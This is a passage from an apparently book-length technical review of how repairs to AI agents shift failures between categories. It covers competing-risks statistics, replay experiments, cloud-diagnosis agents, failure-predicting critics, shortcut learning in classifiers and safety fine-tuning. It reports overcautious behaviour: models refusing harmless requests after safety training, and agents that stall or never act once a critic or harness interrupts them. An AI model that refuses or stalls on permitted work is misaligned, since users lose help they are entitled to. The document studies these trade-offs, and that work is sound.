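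- The model has the right form. In particular, a feature multiplies a risk by the same factor throughout the run, and K is the same for every task.
- φ₁ and φ₂ together take every combination of positive values. There must be tasks with almost no planning risk and any level of tool risk, and the reverse.
- Z₁, Z₂ and K are smooth and strictly increasing, and the slopes of K stay finite near the start of a run.
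- One task serves as the standard, with both factors set to 1, which fixes the scale.

The proof starts with the earliest failures. Hardly any runs have ended by then, so comparing early tool failures across tasks gives φ₂, and comparing early planning failures gives φ₁. Holding time fixed and varying the features over every combination then gives K. Finally, the way tool failures build up over time in tasks with almost no planning risk gives Z₂, and planning failures in tasks with almost no tool risk give Z₁.

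A shop's agent might come close to this last situation when a customer only wants to know where a parcel is. Such requests need almost no planning, so their failures are mostly tool failures. But applying the result to partial cancellations relies on the model's assumed form, and a shop may have no requests that combine trivial planning with difficult tool use.

Abbring and Van den Berg's *The identifiability of the mixed proportional hazards competing risks model* later relaxed some of the conditions for a model in which the causes are related through unmeasured traits of each subject, and extended the results to subjects observed several times. This extension suits agents because a developer can run the same task as often as the budget allows. Runs in which the agent gets past planning show how it handles tool use on that task, but there are no such runs if it fails at planning every time.

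Assumptions are still unavoidable. Shih, Lo and Wilke (2026), in *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks*, write that the limits are wide without identifying restrictions, and that nobody can test the restrictions that narrow them. They therefore aim only to compare the effects of different features. If two features affect only tool failures, the data can show the size of one feature's effect relative to the other's, however the two causes of failure are related. A developer could learn that long tool outputs matter twice as much as a large number of tools, but not how many tool failures would occur after a planning repair.

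### Continuing the runs that failed

A developer can take a failed agent run back to the step before the bad plan, insert a good plan, and let the agent continue, an experiment that is impossible with patients. *CausalFlow* (2026) presents a method of this kind, which replaces one step of a failed run, reruns the later steps, and checks whether the task now succeeds. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes two related methods. DoVer edits a run to test an explanation of its failure, and Causal Agent Replay estimates how changing a step shifts the range of final outcomes.

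Suppose the developer replays all 60 planning failures with good plans, and 20 of them then fail at tool use. The 95% interval for that proportion is about 23% to 46%. For another 1,000 runs like the first, the forecast is 54 to 68 tool failures, a much narrower range than 40 to 100. (This ignores chance variation in the original 60 and 40.)

The developer has to count every replayed run, including those that fail again. *CausalFlow* is designed to find replacements that turn failure into success, so counting only its successful repairs would make unmasking look rarer than it is. The replay also has to undo any effects of the bad plan. For example, if the plan cancelled an order, the order must be open again before the agent continues.

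The result also applies only to the kind of plan the developer inserted, and Prentice and colleagues made the same point about mechanisms. Plans written by a person may be clearer than those the agent will produce after its prompt is changed. To measure the effect of the actual repair, the developer could randomly assign incoming tasks to the old and new versions. That comparison would include any new failures on the kinds of tasks that used to succeed, which replaying only the failed runs would miss.

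### When the repair causes new failures

The theory of competing risks covers unmasking but not side effects. Peterson's limits assume that the repair does not change when a tool failure would occur in each run, so all 900 successes remain successes. A repair that interferes with tool use violates this assumption.

If tool failures rise from 40 to 130 after the repair, unmasking can account for at most 60 of the 90 extra failures, and the other 30 must come from side effects or chance. A rise to 60 is harder to interpret. The 20 extra failures could all be rescued runs, or they could be 3 rescued runs and 17 tasks that used to succeed, and the overall success rate would be 94% either way. To tell these two cases apart, the developer has to look for negative flips, allowing for those that happen by chance.

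Software engineers have their own models of repairs that go wrong. The simplest models of software reliability assume that each repair removes one fault and adds none. Models of imperfect debugging drop that assumption. In a basic version, each repair removes a fault with probability p and adds a new one with probability q. If p is larger than q, the expected number of repairs needed to clear N faults is

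N / (p − q)

If each repair removes a fault with probability p = 0.9 and introduces a new one with probability q = 0.1, a developer needs an average of 125 repairs to clear 100 faults. If q is as large as p, the developer makes no progress on average. Failures recorded before a repair give no information about q, so it has to be estimated from records of past repairs.

Such records exist for operating systems. Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011), in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, examined fixes in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes for bugs found after release were incorrect and had affected users. The proportion was 39% for concurrency bugs, which arise when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with one another. Developers who had never worked on the files they changed made 27% of the incorrect fixes. These percentages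 can't be used as q, because an incorrect fix may simply have failed to remove the original bug.

Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, come closer to measuring how often fixing one failure causes another. They studied regressions, which are bugs that stop a working feature from working, and linked them to the code changes that caused and fixed them. Of 1,542 changes that fixed a regression, 60 (3.9%) also introduced another. The true figure is probably higher, because the researchers could not always trace a bug to the change that caused it.

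In one case, a change stopped a crash in the graphics software for two families of Intel chips, but made the software get the size of a memory table wrong on a third family. The fix for that problem introduced another bug, and it took 290 days to fix all three bugs. On average, bugs in such chains took 2.4 times as long to fix as isolated regressions.

Xiao and colleagues found that 83% of the chains stayed within one part of Linux, such as power management. One reason programmers divide an operating system into parts is to contain the effects of a change. An agent has no comparable boundary between planning and tool use, so repairs to it could plausibly have side effects in more distant categories. The Linux figures can't show whether this happens, and they can't be used to set q for changes to a prompt or a model's training.

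### Recovery and multiple failures

The competing-risks model also fits agents imperfectly because an agent, unlike a person who has died, can continue after an error. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs by agents that operated websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of these errors (52%) without outside help. In one run, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, noticed a step later, and reopened the airline's site.

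Agents recovered less often on the web tasks (33%) than on the desktop tasks (55%). Some of that gap may come from the records, because the web task records had no screenshots and the annotators counted a recovery only when they could see evidence of it. *Harness-Bench* (2026) reports an even higher recovery rate for tool errors, 89.8% in its general sample. Of 1,400 runs that earned full marks, 403 contained an error.

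A planning failure is therefore a planning error from which the agent didn't recover. The 60 planning failures in the example might come from 120 planning errors, half of which the agent corrected. Those corrections used up steps, which may have caused some of the runs to fail at tool use. A repair that prevented all 120 errors could then bring tool failures below 40, which Peterson's lower limit rules out. A repair that only helped the agent recover from bad plans would keep the same 60 runs from failing at planning, but they would have fewer steps left and mistakes in their record, so more of them might fail later than if the errors had been prevented.

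One run can also contain several errors. Duan and colleagues found 613 pairs of errors in which the agent recovered from the first before making the second. In about two-thirds of these pairs, the two errors were of different types. A competing-risks model cannot represent the second error, because in the model the first error ends the run.

Errors may cause a failure jointly. *ParaRecover* (2026), a test of agents that make several tool calls at once, includes runs in which an early error persists, the agent makes new ones, and together they cause the run to fail. If a run fails only because a poor plan and a wrong tool call coincide, repairing either would save it. A developer who forecast the benefit of each repair separately and added the two would count that run twice.

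However, an agent that keeps going after an error leaves some evidence of what would have happened without it, such as the second mistake in the black-lamp run. A developer could search all 60 planning failures for later tool errors, but would have to judge which ones the bad plan caused, because a good plan would prevent those too.

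## What happens when developers repair agents

Developers can't determine a repair's effect from earlier test results alone, so they have to make the repair and count the failures again. Researchers have tried this with changes to prompts, the messages agents exchange, and the software around the agents. But few count the failures in every category afterwards, which makes it hard to tell whether a repair reduced failures or only moved them to other categories.

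### What a before-and-after test needs

The old and new versions of the agent should attempt the same tasks. The same labeller should sort the failures of both, ideally without knowing which version produced them. The labeller should count every category, including the ones nobody tried to fix. The developer also needs the overall success rate.

Take the earlier agent with 60 planning failures, 40 tool failures and 900 successes. The developer repairs its planning and runs the new version on the same 1,000 tasks:

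| Result with the old version | Now succeeds | Now fails at planning | Now fails at tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success (900) | 885 | 3 | 12 |
| Planning failure (60) | 35 | 10 | 15 |
| Tool failure (40) | 8 | 2 | 30 |
| All tasks (1,000) | 928 | 15 | 57 |

Planning failures fall from 60 to 15, but tool failures rise from 40 to 57. Fifteen of the 57 are tasks that used to fail at planning, as we would expect from unmasking. Another 12 used to succeed, so the repair may have made tool use worse. But eight tasks that used to fail at tool use now succeed, although nobody repaired tool use, so some tasks probably switch between success and tool failure by chance. If chance also explains about eight of the 12, the rise is mostly due to unmasking, perhaps with a small side effect from the repair. Running the old version a second time would help show how many tasks switch by chance.

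A repair would cleanly reduce failures if the failure rate in the targeted category fell, no other category's rate rose, and the agent lost no more of its earlier successes than expected by chance.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends a similar procedure. The developer changes as little as possible, replays the same cases several times with the old and new versions, checks whether the failure rate in the target category changed, and looks for new categories of failure. It also recommends checking that the repair took effect. The author gave a coding agent the option of handing work to subagents, but it never did so in roughly 200 trials, so those trials could not show whether subagents help.

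*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) applies different kinds of repair to agents and records which class of failure each repair affects, information that overall scores would not show.

### Repairing a team that diagnoses cloud failures

In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) tested repairs on a pair of agents that investigate faults in large web services. One agent, the controller, decides what to look into. The other, the executor, turns the controller's instructions into Python code, runs it on the service's records and sends back a summary. The benchmark has 335 incidents from a telecom company, a bank and an online market. Five models each attempted all of them, for a total of 1,675 runs.

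A fully correct diagnosis has to identify the faulty component, the time and the reason. Claude Sonnet 4 produced one in 3.9% of runs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the five models, did so in 12.5%.

Claude Opus 4.5 read the runs and answered a yes-or-no question for each of 12 failure types, and the researchers verified its classifications. A run could have several types. These are some of the rates, in per cent:

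| Failure | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS 120B | Solar Pro 2 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread what the data meant | 66.9 | 69.3 | 67.5 | 72.8 | 79.5 |
| Skipped a relevant component or measurement | 68.4 | 57.0 | 66.9 | 53.7 | 73.5 |
| Took a symptom for the cause | 40.0 | 45.4 | 45.1 | 34.9 | 34.2 |
| Wrote code that failed | 1.8 | 41.5 | 13.4 | 13.7 | 65.5 |
| Wrote code that did not match the instruction (share of steps) | 0.5 | 25.5 | 11.8 | 22.5 | 24.8 |

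Kim and colleagues first tried to repair the controller by improving its prompt. They tested two prompts on Claude Sonnet 4, using 70 of the bank's incidents. One required the controller to write a hypothesis for every kind of measurement, so that it would stop skipping some. The other described the common mistakes and instructed the controller to avoid them.

With the first prompt, the controller searched more widely, considering memory use, for example, which it had previously ignored. But it still misread the data at similar rates. With the second prompt, its reasoning mentioned the mistakes, but it still made them. Neither prompt made a meaningful difference to the diagnoses.

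The original rates show why a wider search might help so little. Claude Sonnet 4 misread data in 267 runs and skipped something relevant in 247. There were only 335 incidents, so at least 179 runs had both problems. A prompt that ended all the skipping could therefore have left at most 68 of the 247 runs free of both, and some of those probably also contained broken code. The misreading was visible before the repair, so this isn't unmasking. Kim and colleagues don't give rates for the other categories after either prompt change, so the effect on the whole profile is unknown.

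They conclude that prompts alone cannot fix the main failures. That seems too broad for a trial of two prompts on the weakest of five models. Prompts can work well when the agent is able to follow them. In the database test described earlier, a single instruction to look up the database's structure fixed Granite's guessing.

The second repair changed what the two agents send each other. The executor now returned its code and full output, including error messages, and the controller passed on its whole analysis. The controller could then detect when the code didn't follow its instructions. Communication failures fell in all four models that Kim and colleagues retested, by about 14 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and 15 for Claude Sonnet 4. Runs also took 22% fewer steps.

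The diagnoses improved much less. The reported percentages imply that there were 41 bank incidents. GPT-5 mini went from 0 fully correct diagnoses to 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1 to 3, and Solar Pro 2 from 2 to 3, so the total rose from 3 to 8. Even if the models kept all three original successes, five gains and no losses would happen by chance about 6% of the time. Kim and colleagues say Claude Sonnet 4 also improved but don't give its numbers.

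Better communication is also unlikely to explain Gemini's gain, since Gemini had almost no communication failures to begin with. Seeing the code may have helped it in some other way, or the gain may be due to chance. Gemini's starting score of 1 out of 41 is also surprisingly low. It correctly diagnosed 19.9% of all 136 bank incidents in the main test, which would be about 8 out of 41. Either these 41 incidents were much harder or the test differed in some other way.

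The target failures fell after the repair, but the study can't show whether other errors rose because runs that avoided those failures went on to fail in some other way. The chart of results after the repair covers three kinds of error in individual steps: faulty reasoning, pointless repetition, and code that doesn't match the instruction. It leaves out most of the 12 types, including skipped measurements and symptoms mistaken for causes, and has no separate figure for misread data.

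The third repair dealt with runs that crashed because they used too much memory. A monitor stopped the code before it crashed, restarted the program that ran it, and asked the controller for a version that used less memory. This eliminated these crashes, which had affected 2 of 41 bank scenarios before the repair. A rescued run could still fail in other ways, and most probably did, since so few diagnoses were correct overall. That would be unmasking, but Kim and colleagues don't report what happened to the rescued runs.

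### Whether shared failures come from the architecture

All five models misread data in at least two-thirds of their runs. Kim and colleagues infer that the fault lies mainly in the architecture (the controller, the executor and how they work together) because all five models share it.

But the models also shared the incidents, the data and the labeller, any of which could produce high rates in all of them. If the records are hard to interpret, agents with a completely different architecture might misread them just as often. The cause could also be a weakness common to language models. Kim and colleagues connect the misreading with language models' tendency to generate plausible stories, which a new architecture wouldn't necessarily remove. All five models date from 2025, so the results don't show whether the much stronger models available now have the same problem.

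The communication failures are better evidence because they fell when the researchers changed the architecture. But the original architecture produced hardly any of these failures with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer could apparently avoid them by changing either the messages or the model, so attributing them to only one makes little sense.

Testing the inference about misreading would require changing the architecture while keeping the models and incidents the same. Kim and colleagues suggest adding a module that checks each interpretation against the raw data, but they did not test one.

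*From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) describes HarnessFix, a method that uses failed runs to find and repair flaws in a harness while keeping the model the same. For each of five models, the average gain in task completion across four benchmarks was between 10.3% and 12.5%. The similar gains suggest that the flaws reduced task completion by about the same amount for each model. But these are overall results, so the repairs could have removed different kinds of failure in different models.

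### Interrupting runs that seem likely to fail

A developer can also try to stop failures of any kind while the agent is working, instead of repairing one category. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, called a critic, to predict whether a run would fail. Given examples from a failed run and a successful one, the critic rated the example from the failed run as riskier about 94% of the time.

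When the critic rated failure as likely, the software intervened in one of two ways. A rollback undid the agent's latest action and let the agent try again. An append left the action in place and added a warning that it might lead to failure. Each run allowed up to three interventions. The researchers tested each method with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence, which made four set-ups.

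They used three benchmarks: HotPotQA, which has questions that require combining several facts; GAIA, which has varied tasks for an assistant; and ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. The table gives success rates in per cent, first without the critic and then with it, as a range over the four set-ups:

| Model | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 → 49.7–54.7 | 18.9 → 8.9–14.5 | 5.8 → 6.9–8.6 |
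| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 → 66.7–70.3 | 34.4 → 23.3–31.1 | 14.7 → 13.4–15.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 → 34.7–38.5 | 46.7 → 12.2–16.7 | 16.1 → 15.3–16.6 |

The critic never helped on the first two benchmarks, and it made MiniMax-M2.1 perform far worse. Most of the harm seems to come from the interruptions themselves. On HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B succeeded 57% of the time without interruptions and 51% when the critic chose when to interrupt. When Vasudev and colleagues interrupted it just as often but at random, it succeeded 49% of the time.

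All the lost successes that Vasudev and colleagues traced were on tasks the agent would otherwise have completed within its first two steps. One question asked which star of the television series *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent had the answer, Laurie Metcalf, but the critic intervened before the agent could finish. The agent started searching instead, which triggered another intervention, and this continued until it ran out of steps without answering. They call this a cascade. In one round of 100 questions with Qwen-3-8B, 78 runs had at least three interventions.

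Cascades changed how MiniMax failed. On HotPotQA, runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. The success rates imply that wrong answers fell at the same time, from about 33% of runs to between 15% and 19%. A developer who had installed the critic to prevent wrong answers, and counted only those, would have thought it was working.

Success fell by at least 25 points, which is a clear side effect. The failures also had little to do with the information the agent had. In one Qwen run, the agent had worked out that two novelists had each published more than 15 bestsellers, but after an intervention it answered with a line of code instead of "yes".

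The effect on Qwen-3-8B is less certain. In the same round of 100 questions, the model lost 11 successes and gained 7, which could easily be chance. Choosing the better of two completed runs raised its success rate by 11 points, which suggests that between two runs without a critic, about 11 tasks would go from success to failure and about 11 from failure to success.

### When interrupting helps

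Vasudev and colleagues give a formula for the change in the success rate:

Δ = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Here p is the failure rate without the critic, r is the share of those failures that the intervention turns into successes, and d is the share of successes that it turns into failures (the negative flip rate). The change is positive when

p > d / (r + d)

In a pilot test on 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the time. The intervention turned about 12% of the failures into successes and about 56% of the successes into failures. In 1,000 such tasks, it would fix 107 runs and break 60, which would raise the success rate by 4.7 percentage points. At these rates, the intervention helps only if the agent fails more than 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56) = 82% of the time.

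On the full test of 202 tasks, performance improved from 5.8% to 8.6% in the best set-up. Vasudev and colleagues treat this as evidence of the effect's direction rather than its size. The other two models gained about a percentage point at most, and some of their set-ups did slightly worse than using no critic.

The interventions also fixed some individual failures on HotPotQA. When asked whether Nick Carter or Brady Seals had released more solo albums, Qwen first guessed Carter. After the interventions made it look up the answer, it correctly chose Seals.

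The formula is simple arithmetic, and its value as a forecast depends on r and d staying the same between the pilot and later use. The pilot gives a weak estimate of d, because an agent that succeeds 11% of the time completes only about five of 50 tasks. Vasudev and colleagues warn against using a pilot on one kind of work to predict another. Their combined counts for HotPotQA and GAIA look wrong, because they show GLM-4.7 gaining 58 successes and losing 13, yet its success rate did not rise on either benchmark.

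Delaying the critic's interventions until after the fifth step avoided some of the harm on HotPotQA, where Qwen's success rate was 53% instead of 51%. On ALFWorld, the delay removed the benefit, leaving success at 4.3% to 5.8%. The ALFWorld results don't include a breakdown of the remaining failures, so the effect on the failure profile there is unknown.

### When accuracy and labelled failures both rise

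Cemri and colleagues counted all 14 MAST failure modes after their repairs. They worked on AG2, in which agents discuss mathematics problems, and ChatDev, the simulated software company. In each they tried two repairs: clearer prompts, and a new structure that changed the agents' roles and how they check one another's work. These are the numbers of labels under MAST's three headings:

| Version | Specification | Misalignment | Verification | Total |
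|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG2, original | 625 | 692 | 305 | 1,622 |
| AG2, new prompts | 687 | 796 | 335 | 1,818 |
| AG2, new structure | 171 | 205 | 86 | 462 |
| ChatDev, original | 424 | 447 | 209 | 1,080 |
| ChatDev, new prompts | 372 | 403 | 176 | 951 |
| ChatDev, new structure | 355 | 376 | 169 | 900 |

According to the paper's text, both repairs reduced failures. But AG2's new prompts raised the number of failure labels by 12%, with increases in all three categories, while its accuracy rose by about five points.

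Labeled failures and correct answers can increase together because MAST's failure modes also appear in successful runs. For example, if the new prompts led to longer discussions, there would be more repeated steps and ignored messages to label even as more answers were correct. The agents may also have become sloppier in ways that rarely matter. The totals aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, so this result is undetermined.

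With AG2's new structure, the number of labels fell by 72%, and every category fell by between 70% and 73%. The structure changed how agents check their work, so one might expect verification failures to fall most. The even drop could mean that the structure helped with everything, or that the conversations became shorter and gave the labeller less to mark. Verification failures were 19% of the labels both before and after, so somebody who looked only at shares would hardly notice the repair.

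ChatDev comes closest to a uniform reduction in failures. The number of failure labels fell in all three categories with both repairs, by 12% in total with the new prompts and 17% with the new structure. However, a category's total can fall while one of its failure modes becomes more common, and without results for each task we can't tell how many tasks succeeded before the repairs but failed after them.

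### Failures that survive a repair

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* calls a class of failure persistent only if it survives repeated trials on the same tasks with different model versions. A failure that comes back once may just be common. When a failure persists, the developer should look for where it starts and repair it there.

An agent that searched code sometimes got an empty result, took it as proof that nothing was there, and based its answer on that conclusion. The author tried to fix this by rewriting the agent's instructions to stress covering everything. Costs fell by 28%, but the average score rose by only 0.0048, well within chance. The agent still treated empty results as proof, because the new wording had not changed how the harness handled them.

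The book suggests having the search step label each result "supported", "incomplete" or "failed", so that a later step can reject an empty result before the agent writes its answer. This should address the cause more directly than adding another instruction, but the book gives no before-and-after test of the change.

Changes like this can create new failures. Dividing work between agents can cause information to be lost in handoffs, which can't happen when one agent does everything. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites an experiment by Oskooei and colleagues on questions about code. A planner that delegated to subagents answered 46.2% correctly, compared with 65.2% for a simpler search. Information lost in handoffs caused 41.8% of the subagent system's failures, or about 22% of all its runs, which is more than the 19-point gap between the two systems. These losses look like a side effect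 of the design, although the experiment compared two systems rather than repairing one.

The book cites the MAST and cloud-diagnosis studies as evidence that some persistent failures respond better to structural changes than to prompts. The cloud study fits this interpretation, at least for communication failures. AG2 fits it less well, because its new prompts raised accuracy while its labelled failures increased. Which repair looks better for AG2 may depend on whether the developer counts correct answers or labelled failures.

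### Trading one failure for its opposite

Some failures come in opposite pairs, such as acting too early and never acting. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tests whether agents investigate properly before taking an action with consequences, and breaks down their failures by type and harness. In one test, a GLM model running in a harness called ZCode failed mainly by acting too early, at a rate of 0.66. In another harness, Inspect, its rate of acting too early fell to 0.29, but its rate of never acting was 0.37, and its overall failure rate was almost the same.

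A developer who chose Inspect to stop hasty actions would have succeeded, but about as many runs would still have failed. The change might be worthwhile anyway, because an agent that never issues a refund does less harm than one that refunds the wrong customer. A success rate would not show that difference.

It is unclear why fewer runs act too early and more stall. The runs that used to act too early may now stall, which would be unmasking if they had always lacked a way to finish the investigation. Or Inspect may have fixed some runs and made others too cautious, which would be a side effect. Comparing each task's results under both harnesses would help to distinguish these explanations.

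The same change of harness affected DeepSeek differently. The model acted too early about as often in Inspect as in its original harness, but it failed more often after collecting the evidence. A developer therefore can't assume that a repair tested on one model will change the rates of the same failure categories in another.

Repairing one failure doesn't always worsen the opposite one, but it can. *Beyond the Model* (2026) studied agents that have to recreate a program by running the original and watching what it does. Some agents ran many small experiments without covering the program's main features. Others ran a few, assumed they understood the program, and started writing. An instruction to experiment more would help the second group but could make the first worse.

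A harness called NanoHarness seems to have reduced both problems for Qwen3.7-Max. It cut back wasteful experiments when the agent was stuck and encouraged more when the agent was about to start too soon. On a calendar program called calcurse, the agent ran three experiments with the old harness and passed 62% of the tests. With NanoHarness, it ran 45 experiments. The evidence for the improvement is a chart of how many experiments the agent ran, plus some selected examples. A developer would still need the failure rates to confirm it, because an agent can run a sensible number of experiments and learn the wrong things from them.

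## What happens when safety training targets one failure

Developers can also repair an agent by changing its model's weights, the numbers from which the model calculates each token. This can have wider effects than changing a prompt or harness, because a model uses the same weights for everything it does. A harness rule that requires a second confirmation before a cancellation applies only when the agent is about to cancel something. If a developer instead retrains the model to be careful about cancellations, the model may also handle refunds and address changes differently.

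Most of the evidence comes from safety training, which teaches models not to deceive users, help with crimes or cause other harm. Researchers often train against one failure at a time, and some have measured what happened to the others.

### How fine-tuning works

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a fairly small set of examples. In the simplest kind, each example is a request with a good answer. For each example, the training software calculates the probability the model assigns to each token of the answer, then adjusts the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and the software makes the ones that score well more probable.

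One training step on task A changes the weights from w to

w − η g_A

Here g_A, the gradient, lists how fast the error on A rises as each weight increases, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The same step changes the error on another task, B, by about

−η (g_A · g_B)

The product is positive if the two tasks need similar changes to the weights, and negative if they need opposite ones. In a model with only two weights, with g_A = (3, 1) and η = 0.01, the error on A falls by 0.01 × (9 + 1) = 0.10. If g_B is (2, 0), the error on B also falls, by 0.06. If g_B is (−1, 2), the error on B rises by 0.01. In a large model most of these effects are probably tiny, but they can add up over thousands of steps.

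Developers try to limit the damage by mixing ordinary examples into the training data or penalising the model for moving away from its original answers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents proposed 1,601 ways to train models against particular failures, about 63% of which included one of these two protections.

### When removing one misleading cue strengthens another

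Researchers noticed the problem in image classifiers before they studied it in agents. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) examines shortcuts, which are cues that usually accompany the right answer but don't determine it. It introduces UrbanCars, a set of pictures for testing whether a classifier can tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training pictures, 95% of urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object beside them, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars usually have backgrounds like forest roads and objects like cows. Both cues are misleading in only 0.25% of the training pictures.

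Li and colleagues measured reliance on a cue by how much accuracy fell when that cue was misleading. A classifier with ordinary training was 97.6% accurate on pictures with the usual mix of cues. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 percentage points when only the background was misleading, 11.2 points when only the object was, and 69.2 points when both were.

They then tried four methods that use labels for a cue to make a classifier rely on it less, generally by changing how often or how heavily each training picture counts. These are the losses of accuracy, in percentage points, when the methods had labels for the object but not the background:

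| Method | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.4 | 11.0 | 68.8 |
| gDRO | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| DI | 36.1 | none (2.8 gained) | 35.8 |
| SUBG | 60.2 | none (2.5 gained) | 62.4 |
| DFR | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |

When the four methods had labels for the object, they all reduced the accuracy loss from a misleading object but increased the loss from a misleading background. With SUBG, accuracy on pictures where only the background was misleading fell from about 82% to 33%. When the methods had labels for the background instead, the loss from a misleading object rose from 11.3 points to between 13.6 and 36.4. With labels for both cues, all four methods reduced both losses, but accuracy on the usual mix of pictures fell to between 71% and 92%.

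Other methods work without labels. They train a classifier briefly, assume it has learned the misleading cue first, and correct for whatever it seems to rely on. Whether the background or object loss increased depended on when the brief training stopped. After one pass through the pictures, the classifier relied mostly on backgrounds, and EIIL, one of these methods, cut the background loss to 4.2 points but raised the object loss to 24.7. After two passes, the classifier relied about equally on both cues, and EIIL cut the object loss to 6.8 points but raised the background loss to 21.5.

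The evidence from ordinary photographs is weaker. Li and colleagues found that in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, many training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark, and classifiers had learned to associate it with cartons. Adding the watermark to every test picture lowered a common classifier's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. When the researchers trained a classifier to rely less on texture, the accuracy it gained on cartons from the watermark grew from 30 to 36 points. That increase is only three pictures, because ImageNet has 50 test pictures per class. Across all classes, the watermark lowered accuracy by about the same amount before this training (25.4 points) as after it (25.9 points).

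The same paper proposes a remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, which gives a classifier several final layers, each trained on pictures altered in a different way, such as cars with swapped backgrounds. Another layer predicts which alteration a new picture most resembles and weights the other layers' outputs accordingly. On UrbanCars, this reduced the accuracy losses to 2.1 points for the background, 2.7 for the object and 5.9 for both, while accuracy on the usual mix stayed at 96.7%. The method doesn't need labels for individual pictures, but the developer has to know in advance which cues are misleading.

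### How a repair can expose a weakness

A classifier can become more vulnerable to one cue even if it gives that cue no more weight than before. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows this with a simple mathematical model. The classifier adds up evidence from the car itself and from each cue, and it is right if the total is above zero. A cue raises the total when it fits the car and lowers it when it is misleading.

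Suppose the car counts for 3 points, the background for 4 and the object for 2. The totals are:

| Picture | Original | Object cue removed | Background cue removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cue misleading | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Only background misleading | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| Only object misleading | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Both misleading | −3 | −1 | 1 |

At first, the classifier correctly labels pictures in which only the background is misleading, because the car and the object together outweigh the background (3 + 2 − 4 = 1). Once training removes the object cue, the background outweighs the car (3 − 4 = −1) and the classifier mislabels these pictures. Alavi calls this a loss of accidental support. In general, removing a cue makes the classifier mislabel a group of pictures if the group's total was above zero but no larger than the points the cue contributed.

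The order of repairs matters in this example. If the developer removes the background cue first, the model classifies every picture correctly, because the car's 3 points outweigh the object's 2. A developer therefore doesn't have to remove every misleading cue, as long as the evidence from the car outweighs the remaining misleading cues combined.

Alavi also proves that removing more cues never worsens performance on the worst group of pictures, though it can worsen performance on other groups. The UrbanCars results fit this. All four methods in the earlier table did better than ordinary training when both cues were misleading, but worse when only the background was misleading. A developer who tracked only the worst group would have missed the decline.

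In simulations, 98.4% of the declines the theory predicted occurred. This fell to 35% when Alavi altered only half of the training pictures, which left the classifier partly reliant on the cue that training was meant to remove. The theory covers simple classifiers that add up evidence, whereas a large network can also change how it uses the remaining cues. Alavi's experiments with deep networks still showed declines of the predicted kind.

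The classifier used to get these pictures right, so in the terms used for agents, the new errors are negative flips and a side effect of the repair. An error count taken before the repair would not have revealed the weakness, because the object cue had been compensating for it.

### Replacing one wrong token with another

A similar problem can occur when developers repair a language model's prediction of a single token. *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats a model as failing whenever its most probable next token is wrong. A repair can make the correct token more probable or the wrong one less probable.

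Suppose a model writing Python code needs the word "append" to add an item to a list, but it gives "add" a probability of 50%, "push" 30% and "append" 20%. If training lowers "add" to 10% and the other two rise in proportion, "push" reaches 54% and "append" 36%. The model is now less likely to write "add", but its most likely choice is "push", which is also wrong.

Making "append" the most probable token would fix this line of code. But the model may use the same weights when it adds an item to a Python set, where "add" is correct, so the repair could make it write "append" in code it used to get right. Gu and colleagues use "specificity" to mean a repair's ability to change the intended tokens without changing unrelated ones.

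STAR is designed to repair a model with few side effects by changing very few of its neurons (here, small groups of weights). It selects neurons that contributed most to the wrong token and would help most if changed. On three code-writing tasks, its developers found that STAR had fewer side effects than MINT, an earlier method that changes one neuron per failure, and SGD, a standard training procedure. But they also write that changing any weight will inevitably affect the model's original abilities and any earlier repairs.

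### Refusing harmless requests

The most familiar trade-off in safety training is between helping with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones (over-refusal). In a simplified picture, a model gives each request a danger score and refuses those above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off makes the model help with fewer harmful requests but refuse more harmless ones. Better training could instead make the scores more accurate, which would reduce both failures.

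Harmless requests usually far outnumber harmful ones, so a small rise in the share of harmless requests refused can add more failures than a large improvement on harmful requests removes. Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. It helps with 40 of the harmful requests and refuses 50 of the harmless ones. After training, it helps with only 10 harmful requests but refuses 400 harmless ones. Help with harmful requests falls from 0.4% to 0.1% of all requests, while over-refusal rises from 0.5% to 4%. Total failures rise from 90 to 410. The change may still be worthwhile if the 30 prevented failures were serious enough.

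A test that contains only harmful requests can't detect whether safety training has made a model refuse harmless ones too, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. In a study by Chen and colleagues, groups of AI agents fine-tuned a small model, Phi-4-mini, to do well on one test of harmful requests. The researchers also checked how often each trained model helped with harmless requests, and rejected any that helped less than 58% of the time.

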